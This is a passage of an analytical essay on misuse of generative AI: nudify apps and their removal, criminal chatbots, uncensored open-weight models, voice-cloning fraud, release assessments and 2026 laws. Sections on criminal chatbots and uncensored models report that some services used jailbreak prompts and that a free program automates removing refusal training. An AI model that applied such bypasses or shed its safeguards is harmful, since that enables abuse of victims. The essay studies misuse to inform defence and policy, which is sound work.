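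The ban seems to have worked on the mainstream hubs. Wang and colleagues later found few models of real people there, though they used a different method. Before the ban, a person could come across a model of an actress while browsing a popular website. Afterwards, that person usually had to know about the archive or find someone who did. This is a small obstacle for a regular on 4chan but a much larger one for someone who doesn't know such models exist.

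The ban could not remove copies from private computers. People had already downloaded celebrity models almost 15 million times, so collectors could carry on without any hub. The ban would affect the number of abusers mainly through people who had not yet started, and a count of surviving files gives no information about them.

### App removals and lawsuits

App stores also remove tools, sometimes only after journalists or lawyers intervene. Google deleted three face-swapping and similar apps after Indicator asked about them. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several nudify apps in July 2026 after facing legal action for allegedly allowing them on its store.

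ISD searched both stores before and after one round of enforcement. In March 2026 common search terms still led easily to nudify apps, but by June the same terms no longer did. ISD tested whether the apps were easy to find, not whether people had stopped using them. The Tech Transparency Project's October search showed that a person who wants such an app can still find one among general photo and video editors, although typing "nudify" into a store no longer works.

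Governments have also taken the operators to court. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024. His office said that ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible from California by mid-2025. A site that is inaccessible from California can still be available elsewhere, and Californians can reach it with software that hides their location.

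The investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos and Mantzarlis concluded in July 2025 that the industry was resilient, even though some sites had shut down. Traffic figures partly support this. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that visits to ten leading sites were 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier. MrDeepFakes closed and Civitai's ban took effect during that period. However, the comparison covers only sites that survived. If a rival with a million visits had closed and all its users had moved to these ten, their combined traffic of about 10 million visits would have risen by about 10%. A 4% rise could mean that few users moved, that the closed sites were small, or that users moved to sites outside the ten. To find out, researchers would need to track every site that was open at the start, including those that later closed.

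### Better-measured cases: piracy and DDoS attacks

Researchers have more complete data on two other online activities, one of which is piracy of films and music. Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise of 11 to 14% in legal sales after pirate links disappeared from search results. This is useful evidence because the sales data come from outside the pirate sites. If every user had found another pirate copy, sales would not have changed.

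Sivan, Smith and Telang (2014) tested the same idea with an experiment in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* They asked people to find a film online using a custom search engine, and randomly varied how prominent the pirate links were. People were more likely to choose a legal copy when pirate links were harder to find, even if their first search suggested that they had intended to use a pirated one.

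Blocking a single site achieved much less. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking in the United Kingdom. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites, and use of legal services did not increase. When they blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, use of paid legal services rose by 7 to 12%. Whether users moved to other pirate sites depended on how many convenient ones were left. The closure of MrDeepFakes resembles the 2012 block, since many similar forums stayed open.

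The second case is closer to nudify apps because it is also about a packaged tool for harming a chosen target. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. DDoS-for-hire services let customers with no technical skill launch one for a few dollars by entering the target's address. Sensors around the internet can detect many of these attacks regardless of which service launched them, so researchers can estimate the total number of attacks and not just one service's share.

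Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study of this market, *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) by Vu, Collier and colleagues, as a similar example of resilience. From December 2022, police in several countries seized the web addresses of many services in two waves. More than half of the first-wave services came back, typically within a day, and all of the second-wave services did, typically within two days. But the returning sites had 80 to 90% less traffic than before. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, and the second had little effect. No reduction lasted more than about six weeks.

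Sites reopened within a day of the first wave, which understates its effect, while the steep drop in their traffic overstates it. Total attacks fell substantially and then recovered, which suggests that many customers paused until they found another service.

An earlier British campaign was aimed at the customers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas et al., 2019) describes how the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that such attacks were illegal. During the campaign, from late 2017 to mid-2018, the number of attacks on British targets stopped growing while the number on American targets kept rising. The services were still available, so the most likely explanation is that the warnings deterred people who had not yet bought an attack.

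### Who moves and who stops

These results are compatible if committed and casual users respond differently. In an invented example, a nudify app has 900 casual users who make 2 images a month each and 100 committed users who make 30 each. When the app closes, 80% of the casual users stop making images and the rest find another app. Only 10% of the committed users stop.

| | Users before | Users after | Images before | Images after |
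|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 180 | 1,800 | 360 |
| Committed | 100 | 90 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 4,800 | 3,060 |

The closure has removed 73% of the abusers but only 36% of the images. A researcher studying a forum for committed users would see almost no change, or even a rise if some users had just moved there from the closed app.

The studies of sexual fakes mostly observe the committed group. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted people who post on specialised forums, and Cui and colleagues followed links that such people share. They found that activity continues after a removal, which we would expect of this group whichever view of the tools is right. Website traffic figures include casual users but don't separate them from everyone else. If a site lost 500 people who came once and gained 50 who came ten times, its number of visits would stay the same.

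Casual users were probably best represented in the Grok data from January 2026, when anyone with an X account could make a request and unverified users produced most of the images. The paywall stopped nearly all of those users from making images through the public chatbot. If researchers could follow their accounts, they could see how many subscribed or kept asking, but not how many went on to use Grok's app or a nudify site in private. A survey of the same people could estimate that number. The piracy and DDoS studies suggest that many of them would have stopped, at least for a while, but none of the published counts show how many people gave up after January.

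## Does the pattern hold outside sexual images?

The customer of an undressing app or a DDoS-for-hire service supplies a target, and the tool does nearly everything else. Few crimes are that simple. Defrauding strangers, breaking into a company or making a weapon takes several different steps, and someone with a tool that does one of them still has to do the others.

### When packaging multiplies abusers

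A packaged tool should bring in many new people if it completes the whole act, the target is already at hand, and the user needs nothing else that is hard to get. Undressing a photo meets all three conditions. The photo is on a social-media page, and the image the tool produces is already abusive. A fraudster, by contrast, needs a way to reach many victims and an account that can receive their money without leading the police to its owner. Often he also needs accomplices to move the money, and the nerve to deal with them.

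Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a fraud has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of managing each one. Of 1,000 beginners, about 31 will finish, and a tool that guarantees success at one step doubles that to about 63. Now suppose that making a fake nude has a single difficult step, which 3% of beginners can manage. Without a tool for that step, 30 of the 1,000 succeed. With it, all of them do, which is about 33 times as many.

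Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, say a technology creates a "broadened attacker base" when it lets less skilled people carry out attacks that used to require expertise. They treat this as one factor in how much harm an AI capability does, along with who adopts the capability and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. AI can write such messages cheaply and fluently, but they conclude that this doesn't broaden the attacker base much, because writing is a small part of an operation that still needs infrastructure and expertise.

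Criminals may not want fluent writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. This makes sense if a person has to answer each reply. If a chatbot can handle the early conversation, the scammer has less reason to screen out doubters.

Conversations among fraudsters also suggest that AI has eased some steps much more than others. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine communities on a dark-web forum, with 50,761 accounts and posts from 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering the proceeds. About 72% of the accounts had posted in only one stage, which is consistent with specialists depending on one another. Generative AI was a common subject in the communities where people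 learn and share methods, but it rarely came up in those concerned with carrying out frauds and cashing out. These posts are only indirect evidence of what people do, because someone who launders money with AI's help has little reason to post about it.

### Chatbots for criminals

From 2023, sellers on underground forums offered chatbots that would supposedly write malicious software and scam messages without refusing. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 such services. Eight charged a subscription of roughly $65 to $199 a month. The cheapest sold 50 messages for 78 cents.

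The researchers obtained nine of the 14, and most were wrappers around ordinary models. Four ran on OpenAI's models and two more showed signs of doing so. Another seemed to use a freely downloadable model without safeguards, and the last two relied on prompts meant to bypass a public model's safeguards. In tests, some of the services produced malicious code that worked and evaded common detectors. But their sellers had little control over the underlying technology, and three of the services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024.

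Others may never have worked. The researchers paid for three more services and received nothing. In all, the researchers or other customers reported being cheated by five of the 14 services, the same five that the researchers failed to obtain.

One of those five was the best-known service of all. Lin and colleagues traced 84 cryptocurrency payments to it, worth $28,325 in total, in less than two months of 2023. The seller may have had other accounts, but 84 payments is very few compared with the traffic to undressing sites. The count also includes at least some people who paid for a criminal chatbot and never got one.

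Free versions attracted more interest. Lin and colleagues found 198 of them on two mainstream sites where anyone can publish a custom chatbot. On one of the sites, the malicious chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. However, a chatbot counted as malicious if it gave a usable answer to a malicious request in at least one of three attempts, so many of the users may have wanted only an uncensored conversation.

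For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later extended the data to July 2026. They found many people asking for free access to criminal chatbots and speculating about them, but no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. People who claimed to have developed one much-publicised service described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

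Interest in these products declined after early 2024, and forum users began trying to bypass the safeguards of mainstream models instead. By late 2024 they were complaining that ways to do this were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of AI companies, conclude that the safeguards are making misuse harder for beginners.

Beginners also had less need of a chatbot than outsiders assumed. Hacking forums have circulated scripts for decades, and some businesses rent out attacks to people who can't carry them out themselves. Much of cybercrime was therefore available ready-made before generative AI arrived, and beginners could copy a script instead of asking a chatbot how to write one. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers value the company and status they find in these communities as much as the technical knowledge.

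Forum users began using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale in January 2026, mostly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise. Others announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

A method's absence from forums is weak evidence that nobody uses it, because successful criminals may keep their methods to themselves, and professional gangs and government hackers don't discuss their work there. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum users do share and sell methods in the areas where AI has clearly helped, such as filling websites with spam to earn advertising money. That makes the lack of similar guides for hacking more informative. But the models have continued to improve since the data ended, and each improvement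 lets a tool complete more of an attack.

### Language models without safeguards

A person with the weights of an open language model can weaken or remove its training to refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models altered this way and published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that the site listed more than 6,000 of one common type of altered model, up from about 600 in 2024.

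The 10a Labs data contain a natural experiment. Modifying a model in this way required some knowledge of its internal workings until November 2025, when a free program automated the job. The number of new modified models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of accounts that had ever published one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 in four and a half months. On average, about 29 accounts a month published their first modified model before the program was released, and about 92 a month did afterwards.

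This is a participation effect among suppliers. The job meets the conditions for one because the program does all the technical work, the original model is free to download, and the user needs little more than a suitable computer. People who used the program also published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 for people who used older methods, so there was probably a capability effect too. Better base models and growing interest may explain part of both increases.

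More suppliers did not clearly lead to more use. 10a Labs also counted new applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. The count rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but growth sped up several months before the automated program appeared. 10a Labs links the faster growth to a service that made the models much easier to install. As with image models, convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of files available.

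Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 language models without effective safeguards and sorted them by the uses their publishers described. A model can appear in several rows of the table, which leaves out four other categories, such as violent content.

| Described use | Models |
|---|---|
| Uncensored content in general | 5,056 |
| Sexual role-play | 3,446 |
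| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Sexual storytelling | 2,369 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |

Models for sexual role-play outnumber those for hacking by about eight to one. Much of the sexual material is harmless fiction, though Lin and colleagues also found role-play involving child abuse. Professionals hired to test companies' defences may use some of the hacking models.

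Download counts are a poor measure of misuse here. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but the ten most popular account for almost half. Several of those ten, including the most popular, with 20 million downloads, are ordinary general-purpose models that their developers released without much safety training. Researchers and businesses use such models for many purposes. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also found that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads of modified models.

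Estimates of the share of applications that are malicious differ widely. 10a Labs estimated that 25% of 1,643 applications were malicious, using an AI classifier that nobody had checked against human judgement. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 applications by hand and judged 14 (6%) to be malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two studies covered different periods and defined malice differently, so the true share could be between 6% and 25% or outside that range.

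In Lin and colleagues' tests, models without safeguards answered 69% of harmful requests, while ordinary open models answered 23%. This difference matters most to people who would have given up after a refusal and who already have everything else they need to commit the crime.

### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person's speech from recordings. A newcomer to fraud could use it to imitate a child on the phone, and a frightened parent may not stop to check. The caller would still need the right phone number, some knowledge of the family and a safe way to collect the money.

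There is little direct evidence about who uses voice cloning. Hughes and colleagues found a small but steady number of forum threads about it, starting before ChatGPT's release. Most discussion of its use in scams repeated news reports, and they found no real discussion of successful voice fraud against businesses. They think such fraud is confined to more professional groups, which would make it mainly a capability effect.

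The most detailed account they quote fits that interpretation. In early 2025, a forum user who sold sexual content under a false identity described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making live deepfake video calls. The seller had started with deepfakes and bought a better computer and software as money came in. The tools made an established seller more convincing to customers. Other forum users disputed how well voice cloning worked.

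Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. Losses average about $40,000 per complaint, so the harm is serious. The figures cover all kinds of AI-enabled fraud, and they don't show how many people committed it, because one experienced gang could account for hundreds of complaints.

Fraud also differs from fake nudes in that fraudsters compete for victims. Forum users said that people had become warier of automated messages, and that some potential victims of romance scams now talked to chatbots instead. If 1,000 newcomers start sending the same kind of message, everyone's success rate may fall. New users of an undressing app don't reduce each other's chances of success, because they can upload different photos or even the same one.

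### Did online crime jump when ChatGPT arrived?

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tested whether two public records of online abuse changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used a method called interrupted time series analysis, which fits one straight line to the weekly counts before an event and another to the counts after it:

count = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the event

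Here "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is the size of any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

The first record lists internet addresses that website managers and security systems have reported for malicious behaviour, 464 million in all between January 2022 and October 2023. The weekly count jumped by an estimated 1.12 million, to about a quarter more than the earlier trend predicted. The second record holds reports of cryptocurrency scams, which jumped by about 720 a week and then kept rising.

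Neither record counts criminals. One person who controls 100,000 hijacked computers can add 100,000 addresses to the first list. Both also depend on how many people file reports. If a few large companies connect their security systems to the reporting site, the count rises even if the number of attacks does not.

The suddenness of the jump is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused it. One would expect a gradual rise, because criminals would have needed time to learn what the chatbot could do and build it into their operations. Lin and colleagues found no listing for a criminal chatbot until April 2023. The method counts any lasting change around the end of November 2022 as an effect of ChatGPT's release. But the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed that month, which could have produced both new scams and more reports of old ones. Luu and Samuel controlled only for the price of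 Bitcoin, and only in the second record. They had no comparison group like the ordinary pornography that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used, and Luu and Samuel themselves advise caution about cause and effect.

Other records don't show a similar surge. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. Figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation, rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that had given away web addresses. Phishing did not visibly surge when criminals gained free AI tools that could write their messages, even though it fell when they lost the free addresses. This is good evidence that writing was not what limited phishing, at least in 2023, though slow adoption could still have produced an increase later.

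### Nine experts and the number of attackers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack. They used almost the same four factors as the harm equation for image tools: the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance of success, and the damage per successful attack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated the chance of getting through each one. They estimated the risk without AI, then how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. A computer simulation combined these estimates and their uncertainty into a range for the total harm.

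For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their differences and then estimate again. Even after the discussion, their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. The published summary reports the first three quantities as a group, so it doesn't show whether the experts disagreed most about the number of attackers.

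Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can multiply its success rate by at most 2.5. The number of attackers has no comparable limit, so one expert can expect it to rise by 10% and another can expect it to triple. Also, a model's score on the test problems is evidence of whether it can help with a step, but it provides almost no evidence of how many people would like to attack a company and have so far lacked the skill. The experts' estimates spread further apart as the problems became harder.

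Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts. The models' probability estimates were similar to those of the human experts, but the models often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, which again suggests that nobody has firm evidence about them.

In seven of the nine attacks, the models available at the time increased the estimated harm. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and today's models are considerably more capable than the ones they considered.

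### Weapons and scarce materials

Biological weapons are a very different case from undressing apps. A language model can explain a procedure, but a person would still have to obtain the organism and equipment, learn to work with them by hand, and avoid infection and arrest. AI systems can now provide detailed technical information, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to assess how much these material barriers still hold people back.

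If the barriers are still strong, better instructions will add few capable people, because most people who want to make a weapon will fail at another step. The instructions would mainly help those who already have a laboratory and some training. But a small increase in the number of people involved could matter far more here than it does with undressing apps, because even one more person who succeeds in making a weapon that could kill thousands would be a catastrophe.

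## What this means for releasing open weights

Before releasing the weights of an image or video model, a developer can have testers prompt it for forbidden content and count how often it produces any. This test imitates misuse of a closed model fairly well, because customers can also only prompt the model. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the test does not fully capture the risk of an open model, which people can modify before they use it.

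Such a test estimates only one of the four factors of harm, the chance of success, and only for the unmodified model. If testers got an abusive picture in 2 attempts out of 100, that figure would be the same whether nobody ever adapted the model or a stranger built it into an app with a million customers. The testers are also specialists who already have the software running, so the friction that stops most of the public does not affect them.

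A better test includes fine-tuning. When OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, it reported that versions deliberately retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its thresholds for high capability, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Testing retrained versions gives a more realistic idea of what a skilled team could get out of a model. That may be nearly all a developer needs to know about biological weapons, but for fake nudes, the number of unskilled people who would use the skilled team's work matters at least as much.

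### What a fuller assessment would include

A release assessment could forecast which tools people are likely to build and who would use them. The number of extra usable images from one such tool is roughly

*p* × *N* × *a* × [(1 − *s*) × *q*₁ + *s* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)]

*p* is the probability that somebody builds the tool, *N* is the number of people who would use it, and *a* is the number of attempts each would make. A share *s* of these people would otherwise have used an older tool. The success rate is *q*₁ with the new tool and *q*₀ with the old one. The first term in the brackets is the participation effect and the second is the capability effect, assuming that people who switch tools make no more attempts than before.

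In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build an undressing app on a new model. The app would have 200,000 users making 3 attempts each, and 80% of attempts would succeed, compared with 50% on existing apps. If 60% of the users would otherwise have used another app, the expected increase is 270,000 images, and newcomers to such apps account for 64% of it. If 90% would have used another app, the expected increase is 189,000 images, and newcomers account for only 23%. Going from 60% to 90% reduces the total by less than a third, but it has a large effect on which response makes sense.

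Fine-tuning tests can supply *q*₁. The developer has to estimate *N* and *s* from surveys and earlier releases, and the estimates will be rough, as they were for Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity experts. But it can at least compare a new model with its predecessors on the features likely to attract hobbyists, such as realistic bodies, the ability to work from one photo, and speed on a home computer. People will probably make sexual derivatives of a model that is strong on all of these, even if it did well on the prompt test.

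After release, the developer can't see how people use the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that users may run it on their own machines, on rented general-purpose computers, or through a company that hosts models. The hosting company is the only provider that necessarily knows which model is running, so the developer could arrange for it to do some monitoring. The developer could also watch the hubs, where the number of accounts publishing a modified version of the model for the first time would be more informative than the number of files. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers are working on hidden marks in model weights and on ways to tell whether one model descends from another. These methods could eventually help to show which base models power nudify apps, but nobody has yet made them work reliably after a model is modified.

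Monitoring can alert hubs and app stores to a harmful derivative while it still has few users, and it can inform the decision about the developer's next model, but it can't recall weights that have already been released. Few developers are likely to publish such assessments voluntarily because, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, those who disclose more attract more scrutiny and criticism.

### Where to intervene along the chain

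Governments and companies can intervene at many points between the developer and the user. Hardly anyone has measured these interventions separately, so the table's judgements are partly inferences from the evidence on friction and substitution.

| Lever | Mainly affects | Stops | Who can get round it | Lawful use it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Capability, and participation until somebody shares an unlocked version | People who can't retrain a model | Anyone who can train or download a LoRA | Nudes in art, medical pictures, adult fiction |
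| Staged release | Both, until the weights are out | Users whom the developer can see and block | Users of older open models | Private offline use during the wait |
| Licences | Participation, slightly | Businesses with a name and address | Anonymous users | Adult businesses, if the terms ban all sexual content |
| Hub rules and upload checks | Participation | People who browse mainstream hubs | Communities that keep their own copies | Likeness models made with consent |
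| Bans on single-purpose tools | Participation | Casual customers and traceable operators | Foreign operators and people who run their own models | Undressing pictures of oneself or a consenting adult |
| App-store rules | Participation | Phone users, including many teenagers | Website users and disguised apps | Ordinary photo editors that reviewers misjudge |
| Advertising rules | Participation | People who were not looking for a tool | Anyone who searches or follows a friend's link | Little, unless the rules cover all adult advertising |
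| Payment rules | Both | Customers without cryptocurrency | Cryptocurrency users and users of free tiers | Legal adult sites that lose card payments |
| Penalties for users | Participation | People who expect to be caught | Anonymous users and those who keep images private | Little, if the law requires a lack of consent |

Filtering the training data comes first in the chain and affects everyone who starts from the base model. One shared LoRA can undo much of this effect, so filtering's success depends heavily on the hubs where people share LoRAs. Filtering out nudity also removes material that an illustrator or a medical school might need.

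Staged release gives a developer the best chance to observe participation before the release becomes irreversible. The developer can first offer the model through its own website, then through an API, and then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers. The fine-tuning stage would show what people try to build, although anyone planning something abusive could wait for the weights. Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may burden small developers and academics more than large companies.

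Licences do little to stop malicious individuals, but they are more useful against companies. If a hosting service learns that a customer has broken a model's licence, it has a clear reason to close the account.

Hubs already have rules, but they don't always enforce them quickly. According to reporting cited by Kamachee and colleagues, some banned likeness models that users had copied to Hugging Face stayed online for almost five months despite multiple removal requests. Checking names is also a poor substitute for examining the files. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for seven terms often associated with abusive models, they found more than 29,000 models, but one of the terms was "realistic", so many of those models may not be abusive. Checks on individual files also miss LoRAs that look harmless but become harmful in combination. Still, the *International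 AI Safety Report* describes removal from hubs as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, and casual users determine most of the participation effect.

Companies not involved in image generation, such as web hosts and payment processors, could also make the apps less convenient. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's sign-in worked on 53. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of such tools and asked search engines to steer users away from them. Cutting off card payments would deter beginners and limit heavy users, who buy the most images. Advertising rules would cut few visits to the biggest sites but could still reduce the number of newcomers.

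Penalties for users raise the expected punishment for misuse without adding friction. In the United Kingdom, it is an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to request one. In January 2026 the government said it would make both priority offences under its online-safety law (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The requesting offence could apply to a man who posts a colleague's photo on a message board and asks for a fake, even if he never uses an AI model himself. The police would have to identify him first, which is difficult on an anonymous board. Many offenders are also teenagers. Prosecution may do them lasting harm, and a warning shown when they search for a tool might deter them with less harm.

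### The law in December 2026

| Law | Status | Reaches | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platform duty since May 2026 | Shared images, real or fake | Models, apps and images that nobody shares |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Enacted April 2025 | Developers and providers without reasonable safeguards | Tools that nobody has used to make a deepfake |
| Minnesota chapter 72 | In effect since 1 August 2026 | Apps, websites and other services, and their advertising | Tools that require technical skill |
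| UK offence on nudification tools | In force since 29 June 2026 | Apps and derivative models for that use | Possession, and hosts that remove tools promptly |
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Passed, but not in force in late August 2026 | Apps and derivative models, including possession | Developers of general models |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Ban applies since 2 December 2026 | Tools meant for abuse, and general systems with foreseeable misuse and poor safeguards | Pictures in swimwear or underwear |

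The Take It Down Act prohibits distributing intimate images without consent. It also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act can make abuse less severe by limiting how far an image spreads, but it does nothing about fakes that their makers never share.

Some states go further. Arkansas Act 827 lets the state's attorney general sue "a provider or developer of image generation technology" that somebody used to make a deepfake, if the company lacked reasonable safeguards. That wording could cover developers of base models as well as developers of apps. A Tennessee law makes it an offence to knowingly possess, distribute or produce tools designed to create illegal material. Ding and colleagues note that the Tennessee law could cover a nudify app that nobody has used yet, while the Arkansas law may not.

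Minnesota's law, *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, prohibits anyone who controls a website, app, program or other service from letting people use it to "nudify" a realistic picture of an identifiable person. It also bans advertising such services. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times the actual damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

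Because this law exempts tools that require technical skill, it comes unusually close to banning the participation effect. The Act defines technical skill as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator. Photoshop should therefore remain legal, while a one-click app is banned. The law can also apply to a general chatbot, because it doesn't depend on a service's main purpose. It has no exception for consent, so on its face it bars a service from undressing a customer in their own picture, even if they ask. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* notes that the law may face a free-speech challenge because it regulates access to software rather than directly targeting unlawful conduct.

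The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in generating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the term is broad enough to include a LoRA. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use. The offence could cover a LoRA that adds nudity to uploaded photos, but probably not a general base model.

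Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. An app operator could check who is in each photo, but someone who uploads a LoRA for anyone to download has far fewer ways to do so. A hub commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This encourages hubs to respond to reports but doesn't require them to check every upload. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* also describes a new duty on platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

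The same Act has a stricter offence for tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. It covers possession as well as supply and carries up to five years in prison. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the offence as "prospective" in late August. A government factsheet on the Act explains that offenders were retraining ordinary models on abuse images or on one child's likeness, then selling the retrained models. Existing law banned the images but not the models. The factsheet adds that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

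The EU's rules apply further up the supply chain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent and one on child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

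A company may not put a system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make such material. The ban also covers general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. It takes into account that a developer can do less to correct misuse after an open-source release. It also states that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to make such images.

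It is less clear how the ban applies to weights that a developer simply uploads. The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs other parts such as an interface. But the mention of open-source releases suggests legislators expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

The ban also leaves out realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor explicit sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures that people made with Grok in January 2026 would therefore still be legal under it, even though they distressed the women in them. EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, agrees in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the prohibitions are meant to address real harms, but argues that legislators rushed them and points out that European companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

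### The case for open weights

Most of this law leaves open models available, with good reason, since much of the research on preventing abuse needs them. The teams that tested whether hobbyists could retrain a filtered model, or tried to make retraining fail, had to change the model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments, and that built-in safety filters make some studies impossible. But tracing a model's biases to their origin also requires the training data, which many developers of open models don't release.

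Open weights also let people compete with companies that can afford to train a large model. A small business can adapt an open model for medical notes or legal drafting, and speakers of a minority language can improve one that its developer barely tested in their language. If many products depend on the same closed model, one fault can affect all of them. This is less likely when products use different derivatives of open models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open developers are at a disadvantage because they usually don't receive the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products.

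A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone. The same privacy lets a man make a fake nude from a colleague's photo without anyone noticing. A rule that let the developer see every use would prevent some of this abuse, but it would also end the privacy of everyone else who uses the model.

Openness also affects who decides what a model may produce. The developer of a closed model sets one policy for all its users, including artists, sex educators and adults who make legal pornography. Kamachee and colleagues explain that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual images and abusive ones. A developer can't filter out only the abusive ability, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to it. In some countries the law probably protects consensual nudification as speech.

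In the regulation's preamble, the European Union accepts that the bans interfere with free expression and the freedom to run a business, but considers this justified because they protect other people's rights and are closely tailored. The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, so it restricts much less than a ban on all sexual images or on open models would. Kamachee and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of careless releases, don't call for a ban on powerful open models either. They argue that better safeguards could substantially reduce the harm without one.

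### Can narrow restrictions be enough?

A common compromise, and roughly the approach of the two UK offences, is to restrict the narrow tools and leave base models open. It has much in its favour. A nudify app has few lawful uses, its operator usually needs customers and payments, and removing it takes nothing away from a hospital or a film studio. If the abuse comes mainly from casual users, making the apps harder to find and use could prevent much of it.

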